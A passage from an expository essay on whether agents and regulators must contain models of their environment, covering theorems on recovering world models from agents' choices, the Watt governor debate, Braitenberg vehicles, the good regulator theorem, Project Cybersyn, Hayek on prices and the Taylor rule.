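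In the extension to hidden states, optimal performance surprisingly still determines all the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required tries, and it can do no better than that. It needs knowledge only at the start, when it chooses which alternative to commit to, and it may then achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

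Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The result depends on stating goals in terms of true states, which the agent can't see. If the goals concern only what the agent observes and every state looks the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Penalizing delay might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. So this extension doesn't cover most of what people mean by acting under uncertainty, where an agent has to use what it sees to work out where it is.

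Cifuentes also found much simpler questions. The goal "at most three catches in ten tries" can be met by 176 different sequences of successes and failures. A goal with only two alternatives, such as "either one catch, or four failures in a row", can be just as informative. With the 30 per cent ignition, an optimal attendant prefers one catch to four failures in a row, because 0.3 is greater than 0.7⁴ = 0.24. But he prefers three failures in a row to one catch, because 0.7³ = 0.34. These two answers place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. For an optimal agent, the error with these questions shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the 2025 bound. An agent can therefore be much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still reveal through its choices how the world works.

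### What memory has to keep apart

When an agent can't see everything that matters, it has to rely on memory, as the shopkeeper did. Nayebi calculated how much an agent loses by forgetting, without assuming that the agent is optimal or that its memory is as small as possible. Suppose the shopkeeper used the same note for reports of 20 and 90 per cent, and could then bet for or against rain at even odds. If she always bet on rain, she would do as well as possible after a report of 90. After a report of 20, she would win 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, losing three quarters of her best possible chance of winning. Her average loss over the two reports would be 37.5 per cent, and no other way of betting with that note does better. An agent that loses less than this on average must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two reports.

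Nayebi showed that if two agents do well on the same bets and neither stores unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match, apart from the labels. This holds only for distinctions that the bets test, and only when one side of the bet is clearly favoured. An agent need not remember a difference that never affects its success.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues studied agents that must act in several environments without knowing which one they are in. They proved that if a nearly optimal agent has to pass through the same point in two environments, and each requires a different action there, then its memory at that point must differ between them. The difference must be large if the agent is close to optimal and the wrong action would greatly reduce its performance.

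Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, as instructed. In half the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one. They trained several kinds of agent, eight times each, then checked whether a simple classifier could detect the swap from an agent's internal activity at the fork.

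| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first visit to the fork | Classifier accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Sees the last few steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 1.00 | – | – |

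On the first visit, no agent had any evidence of which controls it had been given, and the classifier did no better than chance. Once an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier could almost always identify its controls from its internal activity. The memoryless agents' score of 0.19 overstates how much a lack of memory hurts performance, because they often wavered at the fork until time ran out, whereas an agent that committed to one arm would succeed half the time. The recurrent networks' lower scores are probably due to training difficulties, since a recurrent network that was given information about the controls also reached only 0.78.

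Memory needs only one bit to distinguish two environments, which is far less than a model of either. To prove that the local transition probabilities can be decoded from memory, Yamin and colleagues also had to assume that the memory contains enough to estimate how well each action would serve a range of additional goals, chosen to test predictions one step ahead. For the recurrent network that saw only positions in ForkWorld, a decoder using its memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common result was wrong 46 per cent of the time. For the agent without memory, the decoder was no better than guessing. As in the rain example, a wider range of goals requires the memory to hold more.

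### Models in pieces

The assumption that one maximum failure rate applies to all goals up to depth n is strong, and it becomes stronger as n grows. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. So one can't assume a fixed failure rate for such an agent and then obtain an arbitrarily accurate model by increasing n.

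The restriction to agents without memory matters because such an agent can't even follow the instruction "press white, then press black" if pressing white leaves the state unchanged. It would press white forever. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem may use their whole history. Still, real agents probably know some parts of their environment much better than others. Lu and colleagues point out that success at a web task often depends on a single step, such as logging in, while mistakes about pages the agent never visits are harmless.

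They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ, which must be below one half, the error of the estimate is at most:

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For an optimal agent and n = 24, this guarantees an error of no more than 0.02. If δ is 0.1 and P is one half, the limit is 0.056, and increasing n cannot reduce it below 0.031. We can therefore guarantee a limit on the error for the login step if the agent handles that step well, even if it performs very badly elsewhere.

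A practical drawback of the certificate is that Lu and colleagues' procedure needs the true probability as an input. It checks whether that probability is consistent with the agent's choices, so it is better suited to testing an agent than to learning about the world from one. It is useful when engineers know how a critical step works and want to find out whether an agent does too.

### Is the recovered model one that the agent uses?

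A similar difficulty affects the original method. Inferring facts about the world from an agent's choices requires knowing that the agent is competent. But checking its failure rate requires knowing the best possible success rate, which depends on the probabilities that the method is supposed to find. If the boiler attendant wrongly believed that the ignition caught 60 per cent of the time, he would first press white at k = 6, and the questioner would conclude that the probability was 0.6.

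Richens and colleagues offer a different reading for such cases: if one assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, one can use the same questions to recover that model, whether it is right or wrong. An overseer often wants to know the agent's own model, but this reading assumes that the agent has one, which was the point in dispute. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent that has an excellent model but plans badly would make poor choices, and estimates based on those choices would be poor too.

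No real system meets the conditions exactly. Outside games, few environments have a fixed, finite list of states, and in most the probabilities change and deadlines matter. Even the small test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to ask about. The experiment suggests that the result degrades gradually when an agent doesn't fully meet the assumptions, but it tested only one kind of agent in one kind of environment.

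If the conditions did hold, the theorem would show that we could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses those probabilities for planning or anything else. Like the dial attendant who looked up her turns, the boiler attendant could look up the right first button for each goal in a book compiled by someone else, and we could still work out the 30 per cent from his choices.

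Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no book could be big enough to hold an answer for each one. An agent that could pursue them all would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, such as a table of transition probabilities. This is a good argument about truly general agents, but it depends on the limits of storage, which are not part of Richens and colleagues' theorem. Their proof also uses only about n goals for each transition, so a book of eleven answers would pass the test on the boiler's ignition with ten tries. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a model unless the agent does equally well on goals that nobody could have prepared it for.

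Finding out whether an agent consults a model requires looking inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to find the activity that represents some state of the world, then alter it and see whether the network behaves as if that state had changed. The attendant's book has no entry for how often the ignition catches, so there is no single entry to change that would shift all his answers. Someone who wanted him to act on a different probability would have to rewrite the answers one by one.

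## Regulators with no apparent model

The speed governor of an old steam engine consists of two heavy balls on hinged arms and a linkage running to a valve. It keeps the engine close to a steady speed, though it contains no apparent model of the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that minds might work the same way, with nothing inside them that represents the world. Roboticists had already begun building machines on a similar principle.

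### How the Watt governor works

A steam engine's pistons turn a flywheel, whose speed changes with the steam pressure and the workload. The cotton industry needed a steady speed for spinning and weaving. Van Gelder described how a computer would provide one. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed and how far to move the throttle valve, then move the valve and start again.

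James Watt instead adapted a device that millers already used in windmills:

1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a ball on the end of each.
2. If the engine speeds up, perhaps because some of the looms have stopped, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards.
3. The rising arms move a linkage that partly closes the valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down.
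5. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The angle φ between the arms and the spindle obeys this equation:

φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′

Here ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g gravity and r the friction at the hinges. φ′ is how fast the angle is changing and φ″ is its acceleration. The first term describes how the spin throws the arms outwards, and the others describe how gravity pulls them back and friction slows them. At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle where cos φ = g / (l(nω)²). Arms 40 centimetres long settle at 40 degrees when the spindle turns 54 times a minute, 52 degrees at 60 turns and 59 degrees at 66. A second equation describes how the arms affect the engine through the valve. The engine and the arms therefore influence each other continuously, and the process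 has no separate steps of measuring, calculating and adjusting.

The governor doesn't hold the speed exactly. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open, which requires the arms to hang lower and the engine to run slower. Like the proportional controller in the computer room, the governor leaves an error, so the internal model principle doesn't require it to contain a model.

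### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

Van Gelder took a representation to be a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. He called it misleading to think, as many people do, that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed in this sense, and pointed out that representations never appear in standard explanations of the governor.

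Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the word "representation". The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could. Nobody understands the governor without seeing this.

Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the arm angle and the speed wouldn't be enough for the angle to represent the speed. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post that defends him, adds that ice cream consumption correlates with accidental deaths but doesn't represent them. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough. He thinks a representation also needs a user, something that relies on it to act, and that the valve uses the arm angle this way.

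Another of van Gelder's objections was that even the correlation is poor, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes. Bechtel first answered that a representation can be wrong. If engineers build an alarm to detect radiation leaks, its alarms represent leaks even if every one is false. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, preferred an answer by Nielsen, who solved the governor's equation for the engine's speed:

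ω = (1/n) √[(φ″ + (g/l) sin φ + rφ′) / (cos φ sin φ)]

Anyone who knows the angle of the arms, how fast it is changing and its acceleration can therefore calculate the engine's exact speed at that moment, despite the lag. But this seems a weaker answer than the first one, because the valve's opening depends only on the angle. The valve, which is supposed to be the user, still responds to an outdated reading.

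Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest. The arms and the engine determine each other's behaviour at every moment, and he thought this relationship too subtle to describe as one standing in for the other. Bechtel thinks one can still stand in for the other when each influences the other, and he seems to be right. A speedometer shows a driver's speed even though it also affects how fast she goes. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a later post on the same blog, concedes that Bechtel's 1998 paper may have changed the blogger's mind.

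Bechtel concludes that every control system must use representations. He means that a controller must carry information about what it controls, or about whatever affects it, and use that information to regulate. This is a weak requirement, which the governor and any other regulator that works by feedback will meet. Neither philosopher claims that the governor contains a predictive model. Its arms show roughly how fast the engine is running, but nobody could use them to predict how fast it would run with the valve half open.

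Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, objects that opponents of representation rely too much on intuitions about devices as simple as the governor. He suggests comparing the mind instead with the MONIAC, a computer that uses flowing water. Ashby's electrical circuit supports his point, because it contains no symbols, yet an engineer can use it to predict how a heavy wheel will move. So a regulator may contain a model even if it works nothing like a digital computer.

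### Following a light and collecting cans

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy vehicles with very simple wiring. One has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor's wheel turns.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor 4. Because the wires are crossed, the right wheel turns at speed 6 and the left wheel at speed 4, which swings the vehicle to the left. Once it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it drives straight ahead, speeding up until it hits the lamp. With uncrossed wires, it would turn away from the light. Braitenberg called the first kind of vehicle aggressive and the second a coward, although he knew they contained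 only wires. The difference between the two readings serves as an error, which the vehicle reduces without computing the lamp's position. If someone switches the lamp off, the vehicle keeps no record of where the lamp was.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots along these lines in the 1980s. Other robots of the time typically used their sensors to build a map, planned a route on it and only then moved. This was slow, and the map was out of date as soon as someone moved a chair. Brooks held that a robot should use the world as its own model and look again whenever it needed to know something, because the world is always up to date and contains every detail.

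His robots ran several simple behaviours at once. One turned the robot away from anything too close and another made it wander, each with its own short path from sensors to motors. A robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach out when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that drove the robot up to the can, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers. Herbert would therefore take a can from a person as readily as one it had found itself.

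This method uses few resources and is robust, but it works only if the robot can sense what matters when it has to act. Bechtel cites Clark and Toribio, who argued that tasks such as long-range planning are "representation hungry" because the relevant objects and events are absent. The shopkeeper, for example, couldn't look at the morning's weather report again in the afternoon. A robot also can't observe what would happen if it did something it has never tried.

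### Beliefs for a thermostat

Researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, have produced many agents that regulate with no apparent model. These look like counterexamples to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues reply with a different notion of a model in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it senses more. The proof doesn't require the controller to be autonomous, as Wonham's did, or to sense everything in its environment.

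They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent has states x and the environment has states y. In the formulas below, s is a sensor reading rather than the state of the steered system. Each time step has three parts:

1. The agent's state determines its action: a = r(x).
2. The environment changes and produces a reading: (y′, s) = e(y, a).
3. The agent changes in response to the reading: x′ = u(x, s).

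In a simple example, a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heating is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. "Cold" turns the heating on, "warm" turns it off and "fine" leaves it as it is.

The *good set* G contains every acceptable combination (x, y) of agent and environment states. Here, those are the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. G can also limit the agent's own state, so the theorem covers an animal that regulates its own temperature.

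A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if at least one such set exists. The thermostat's regulating set has four members:

| Heating | Room now | Room next | Reading | Heating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Fine | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Fine | Off |
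| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |

The good set also includes the combination of heating on and 21 degrees, but the regulating set doesn't, because the room would reach 22 degrees at the next step.

The *belief map* ψ assigns to each agent state all the environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

So ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}. An observer can say that while the heating is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. Like the beliefs in Baltieri and colleagues' work, these beliefs list possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

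For this to make sense, the beliefs must change as a careful person's would. Someone who believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and knows that the heating is on, expects 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads "warm", she can conclude that the room is at 21. The thermostat turns off, and its new belief is "20 or 21", which is vaguer but still right. Virgo and colleagues allow this sort of forgetting. They require only that the new belief include every state that she would still consider possible:

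update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)), for every x and s

Here update(B, a, s) is the set of states y′ that the environment could reach from some state in B, given action a and reading s.

The observer also attributes goals to the agent. In state x, the agent's goal is for the environment to be in one of the states in φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}. The agent is a good regulator from its own point of view if its beliefs meet the consistency condition, at least one of its states has a non-empty belief, and ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x, so that it always believes its goal is satisfied.

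The proof shows that these three conditions are equivalent to the three that define a regulating set:

- R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty.
- R lies within G exactly when every ψ(x) lies within φ(x).
- The system never leaves R exactly when the beliefs are consistent. Staying in R means that for every y in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in the belief that goes with the agent's next state. The states y′ that come with a particular reading s are exactly the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so this is the consistency condition.

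An agent therefore regulates an environment in this sense if and only if an observer can interpret it as having these beliefs and goals. If the system starts in R, the beliefs are also true, because the environment's actual state is always among those the agent considers possible.

The definition of regulation is weak, however, because it doesn't require the agent to recover from anything. A thermostat turned on in a room at 10 degrees will warm the room to the target range, which is most of what people want from a thermostat. But until the room reaches 19 degrees, the belief that it is at 19 or 20 is false.

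### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues admit that the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, one action and one sensor reading. The theorem applies to it as long as the door stays open. However complicated the building around it is, the belief the theorem assigns to it is always the whole regulating set, which amounts to "things are fine now, so they will be fine next".

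A detective is at the other extreme. She examines clues and questions witnesses, eliminating suspects until only one remains. What she finds out changes her internal state, which determines her beliefs, so the model the theorem attributes to her should reflect what she knows. The thermostat falls between the two, with two beliefs that overlap at 20 degrees.

The theorem covers all these cases because it places the model partly in the observer. The function e is a predictive model, since it gives the result of every action in every state, but the observer supplies it, and nobody could recover it from the thermostat. The observer also decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. If 18 degrees also counted as acceptable, the observer could choose a larger regulating set, and would then interpret the same thermostat as believing that the room was at 18, 19 or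 20 whenever the heating was on. The environment needn't be the real one, so a doorstop has a model, in this sense, of every building in which it would hold a door open.

Virgo and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who studied how people explain a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. They argue that the observer's choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the system's behaviour has to be consistent with it. This defence is reasonable, because if someone wired the thermostat backwards, the room would always leave the range from 19 to 21 degrees, and no choice of beliefs would make the thermostat a good regulator for that range.

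But the theorem gives no measure of when a model stops being trivial. Virgo and colleagues suggest that it depends on how "intertwined" the agent is with its environment, but they don't develop the idea. Counting how many different beliefs the agent has wouldn't be enough. If someone glued an accurate clock to the doorstop, an observer could attribute a new, correct belief about the time to the doorstop every minute, but these beliefs wouldn't help it hold the door open.

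### When the builder has the model

A *design-time model* is a model used to build or choose a regulator that does not itself contain one. The person who put the doorstop under the door, for example, knew that the door would otherwise swing shut. Watt had to know that the arms rise when the spindle turns faster and that an engine slows down when it gets less steam. With the linkage reversed, rising arms would open the valve and the engine would run faster still. Braitenberg likewise had to know which sensor receives more light to choose between crossed and uncrossed wires. The integral controller can adapt to a clogged cooler, but its designer still has to know that the cooler lowers the temperature.

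This explains many of the apparent counterexamples without claiming that objects such as doorstops have beliefs. The predictive model is in the designer's head. Virgo and colleagues reject the conclusion they find in Conant and Ashby, that a designer must always begin by building a model. Someone could instead use trial and error, connecting the linkage both ways and keeping the one that worked. Evolution produced the cow's reflexes without predicting anything, because animals whose reflexes failed left fewer offspring. Such designs reflect what worked in the past, but there may never have been a model that could predict the effect of a different design.

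A regulator that depends on its builder's knowledge also has trouble when the steered system changes. Suppose a mill buys an engine meant to run twice as fast as the old one but keeps the old governor. The arms will start closing the valve at the same engine speed as before, so the governor will hold the new engine to roughly the old one's speed. Anyone who knows the equation can see that the spindle needs gearing that turns it half as fast for a given engine speed, but the governor can't change its own gears.

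Bechtel notes that on Watt's original engines, the swings in speed after a small disturbance soon died away, but on later, more powerful engines, the governor could keep the speed oscillating around the target indefinitely. The likely reason is that the governor's arms respond late, like the cooler that acted on an old reading, and the same valve movement has a larger effect on a more powerful engine. Engineers had to stop the oscillations either by working out how the new engine and the governor affected each other or by experimenting until something worked.

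## Steering an economy by central model, simple rule or price

Nobody understands an economy as well as Watt understood steam engines when he fitted a governor to one. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper implies that anyone who wants to steer an economy must model it first, and Chile's government started building such a model about a year after the paper appeared. Friedrich Hayek had already argued in 1945 that market prices coordinate much of an economy without a central model, and in 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed setting interest rates by a one-line formula.

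### Chile's economic simulator

Stafford Beer was a British cybernetician who advised companies on management. Using ideas from the human nervous system, he looked for ways to keep a firm stable while leaving its parts independent. Consultants still use his "viable system model" to diagnose and design organizations, and they count Conant and Ashby's theorem among its basic tenets.

In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Chile's state development corporation, wrote to ask Beer for advice. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalizing firms and struggling to manage them. According to Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, by the end of that year it had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Beer and a Chilean team designed a system with four parts:

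1. A network of telex machines, which send typed text over long distances, would carry production figures every day to the only mainframe computer available to the project.
2. Software called Cyberstride would search these figures for significant changes.
3. A simulator called CHECO, for "Chilean Economy", would let officials try out long-term policies.
4. Officials would meet in an operations room to look at the results and decide what to do.

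Cyberstride sorted changes into four kinds. Suppose a cement works normally makes 100 tonnes a day and its output drops to 80. If the next day's figure is 100, the drop was temporary, and if it is 80 again, output has settled at a lower level. A figure of 60 would suggest that the works is losing 20 tonnes a day, and 64 that it is losing a fifth of its output each day. Real figures are too noisy to distinguish these cases in two days, so the software used Bayesian statistics to weigh them and revised its forecast as more figures arrived. Beer expected this to replace long printed reports based on monthly or yearly data, and to help the government focus on the industries that most needed attention.

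The method saves attention by discarding information. If a factory's output leaves its normal range one day in twenty, a daily signal that shows only whether it has done so carries about 0.29 bits on average. By Ashby's law, officials who respond to that signal alone can't remove more than 0.29 bits of uncertainty a day beyond what they could remove without it. For the permanent version of the software, Chilean researchers also had to study every nationalized enterprise, choose which indicators to watch and set a normal range for each.

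Cyberstride's forecasts extended the pattern in past figures, so they couldn't show how much cement the works would make if the ministry sent it more coal. CHECO, the simulator, was meant to be a predictive model of the economy that could answer such questions. Beer called it "the government's experimental laboratory". It was written in DYNAMO, a language for *system dynamics*, which represents a system as quantities that build up or drain away and affect each other through feedback.

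It didn't get far. An early version was only beginning to take shape in March 1972, and Medina writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that Chile never completely implemented Cybersyn. Researchers have since found the original CHECO model and converted it to modern software. Their conference abstract, *Aprendiendo del pasado*, describes the model as probably the first public use of system dynamics to model a national economy, and reports "many construction issues".

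The telex network, by contrast, soon proved useful. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike intended to bring the economy to a halt. The government extended the network along the length of the country, and by Beer's estimate it carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to learn which roads were open, keep track of the government's own trucks and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. This is good evidence for the value of prompt information but little evidence about the simulator, because the people reading the messages had to work out for themselves what would happen if they sent a truck one way or another.

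The strike left Flores doubting that even a finished Cybersyn could cope with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding, the loss of foreign credit and the threat of a coup. Much of the problem was that the government had too few possible actions, which more information can't fix. A perfect forecast of the copper price, for example, would give a government time to prepare but no way to change the price. The United States was also working to damage the Chilean economy, and in September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende and ended the project. Cybersyn's fate therefore isn't evidence for or against steering an economy by a central model, because nobody had yet used one to steer.

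### Hayek's tin

In his last year in Chile, Beer argued that workers should design the models of their own factories, because nobody knows a plant better than someone who has spent a working life in it. Hayek had argued from much the same fact in 1945 that central planning couldn't work well.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that if one mind knew everything people wanted and every resource available, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of pure logic. Economists had already worked out that, at the best allocation, the rate at which people would trade a little of one resource for a little of another must be the same in all their uses. If a solder maker would give up three kilos of copper for one more kilo of tin, for example, and a canner only two, both could gain by exchanging some of the canner's tin for some of the solder maker's copper.

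But no single person ever has these facts. Many belong to what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to leave half empty. He thought statistics couldn't convey this knowledge to a planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality.

In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. Its price rises and users economize. Hayek considered it "very significant" that they don't need to know which of the two has happened.

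Some invented figures show why. Three industries buy tin, and the amount each wants, in tonnes, depends on the price:

| Price per kilo | Canners | Solder makers | Bronze foundries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| £12 | 43 | 29 | 18 | 90 |
| £14 | 36 | 28 | 16 | 80 |

With a supply of 100 tonnes, the price is £10. If a mine floods and supply falls to 80 tonnes, the price has to rise to £14 before demand matches supply. Suppose instead that the mine stays open but a new industry takes 20 tonnes at any of these prices. Only 80 tonnes remain for the old users, so the price again rises to £14. In either case, the canners cut back from 50 tonnes to 36, perhaps by putting more food in glass jars.

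The price can approach £14 without anyone calculating that figure. Suppose sellers add 10p to the price each day for every tonne of demand they can't meet. After the flood, 20 tonnes of demand go unmet, so the price rises to £12. The shortage is then 10 tonnes, which takes the price to £13, and further rises of 50p, 25p and so on bring it closer to £14. The total rise depends on the sum of past shortages, much as the integral controller's output in the computer room depended on the sum of past errors. Traders can also act on the cause of the shortage. A trader who hears about the flood can buy tin at once, which raises the price before any canner runs short.

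### Does a market hold a model?

In this example the market has a mapping model because the price, and the quantity each industry buys, are functions of the state of supply and demand, even though several states lead to the same price. Actual tin prices also move with rumours and mistaken guesses, so the function is at best approximate.

The price also carries information about the state. If a normal year, a flooded mine and a new use for tin are equally likely, a canner starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which has occurred. The price removes 0.92 bits by showing whether tin is scarce. The remaining 0.67 bits concern why tin is scarce, which doesn't affect how much the canner should buy.

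A predictive model is harder to find. Suppose the government wants to know how banning tin cans would affect the price. Nobody could tell from a price of £14. One could work it out from the table, but that isn't stored anywhere in the market. Each canner and foundry knows roughly what it would do at other prices, so each has a predictive model of its own small part of the market. Hayek's point is that these partial models can work together without anyone assembling them.

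A higher price gives people an incentive to use less as well as information, as Angry Bear's *Hayek on The Use of Knowledge in Society* points out. A telex about the flood would have informed the canners without giving them a reason to buy glass. Hayek's mentor Ludwig von Mises had already criticized socialism for its lack of incentives. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains that Hayek went further, arguing that planners would lack the necessary information even if everyone were willing to carry out the plan.

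Hayek's argument explains well how steering can happen without a central model. The tin story illustrates this but doesn't measure how well real markets perform. It also doesn't specify what the market is steering towards. In the example, the shortage disappears, which counts as success if the target is for demand to equal supply. But demand means what people are willing and able to pay for, so the market still meets that target when a small foundry that can't afford £14 drops out. Smoke from the tin smelters doesn't affect the price unless someone makes the smelters pay for it. A government with a different target, such as stable prices across the whole economy, needs an additional means of steering.

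### A one-line formula for interest rates

A central bank steers inflation mainly through a short-term interest rate. Raising it discourages borrowing and spending, which slows the rise in prices after a delay. In the United States, the Federal Reserve steers the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The economist John Taylor proposed a formula for it, now known as the Taylor rule, in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993):

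i = π + 2 + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate and π is inflation over the past year, both in per cent. The inflation target is 2 per cent. The *output gap* y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its potential, roughly the most it can produce without pushing inflation up. With 4 per cent inflation and no output gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 per cent.

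| Inflation (%) | Output gap (%) | Interest rate (%) | Interest rate minus inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | −8 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The last column shows the real cost of borrowing, which accounts for inflation reducing the value of the money the borrower repays. When inflation rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the rule raises the interest rate by 3 points, so the real cost rises. A bank that raised its rate by only 1 point would lower the real cost and push inflation up further.

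The Taylor rule is a mapping model, and its output carries information about the economy. It isn't a predictive model, because nobody could use the formula to work out what inflation would be if the bank chose an interest rate of 5 per cent instead of 7. In this respect it resembles the caretaker's card of heating settings, and a clerk with no training in economics could apply it.

Taylor still used models to design the rule. *Policymaking After Rational Expectations* (Taylor, 2013) describes his years of research on rules of this kind in mathematical models of the economy. He began with models in which prices adjust slowly and people anticipate policy, and later added staggered wage agreements, the effects that countries have on each other and parameters estimated from data. He says the estimated parameters brought the work close enough to practice for the 1993 paper. Watt's governor was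 also designed using models, but Taylor was much less sure how the economy worked than Watt was about the steam engine.

### Testing rules in rival models

A rule derived from a model may fail when the model is wrong. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999) tested for this danger in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, using four models of the American economy: Fuhrer and Moore's, Taylor's, Orphanides and Wieland's, and the Federal Reserve staff's. The models differed in many respects, including how prices and spending change over time.

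For each model, Levin and colleagues looked for the versions of a rule that kept inflation and output as steady as possible. Beyond a certain point, a rule can make inflation steadier only by letting output vary more, so the best versions form a curve, called the policy frontier. They also limited how much the interest rate could vary, which ruled out violent changes in policy. They could then take a rule from one model's frontier, run it in another model and measure how far it fell short of the second model's frontier.

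The simple rules that came out best don't set the level of the interest rate, as Taylor's does. They set the change in it:

new i = old i + a(π − 2) + by

The numbers a and b set how strongly the bank reacts. In all four models, these *first-difference rules* did much better than Taylor-type rules and about as well as complicated rules that respond to more variables or to more of the past. A first-difference rule from one model's frontier also came very close to the frontier in each of the other three. The complicated rules usually did poorly outside the model they were tuned for.

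The computer room example helps explain both results. A complicated rule can depend on a pattern that exists in only one model, just as one controller worked only for alternating heat. A first-difference rule is an integral controller because it keeps changing its action until the error is gone.

Suppose the economy is in balance only when the interest rate is 3 points above inflation, while the Taylor rule assumes 2. If the economy settles down with no output gap, the extra point has to come from the rule's inflation term, so inflation has to stay at 4 per cent. A first-difference rule doesn't need this assumption, because it would keep raising the interest rate for as long as inflation was above 2 per cent. The bank therefore needn't know the correct level in advance.

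This is good evidence that a regulator can do well without consulting a detailed model, and that tuning it too closely to one can do harm. But finding this out required four models, all of which assume that people's expectations are consistent with the model, that wages or prices adjust slowly, and that monetary policy doesn't affect real output in the long run. The simple rules work well despite the differences among these models, but if the shared assumptions are wrong, a rule could do well in all four and still fail in practice.

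### When the output gap is wrong

Nobody can measure an economy's potential output directly, as a thermostat measures a room's temperature. It has to be estimated with a model, even if that model is only a line drawn through past growth. A central bank that uses the Taylor rule therefore relies on a model, because the value of y depends on that estimate.

In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000), then at the Federal Reserve, applied Taylor's rule to the figures the American government published during the high inflation of the 1970s, before later revisions. The rule would have set interest rates not very different from those the Federal Reserve actually set. Several earlier studies had suggested that rules like Taylor's could deliver both low inflation and a stable economy, which had made the inflation look like the result of ignoring such a rule.

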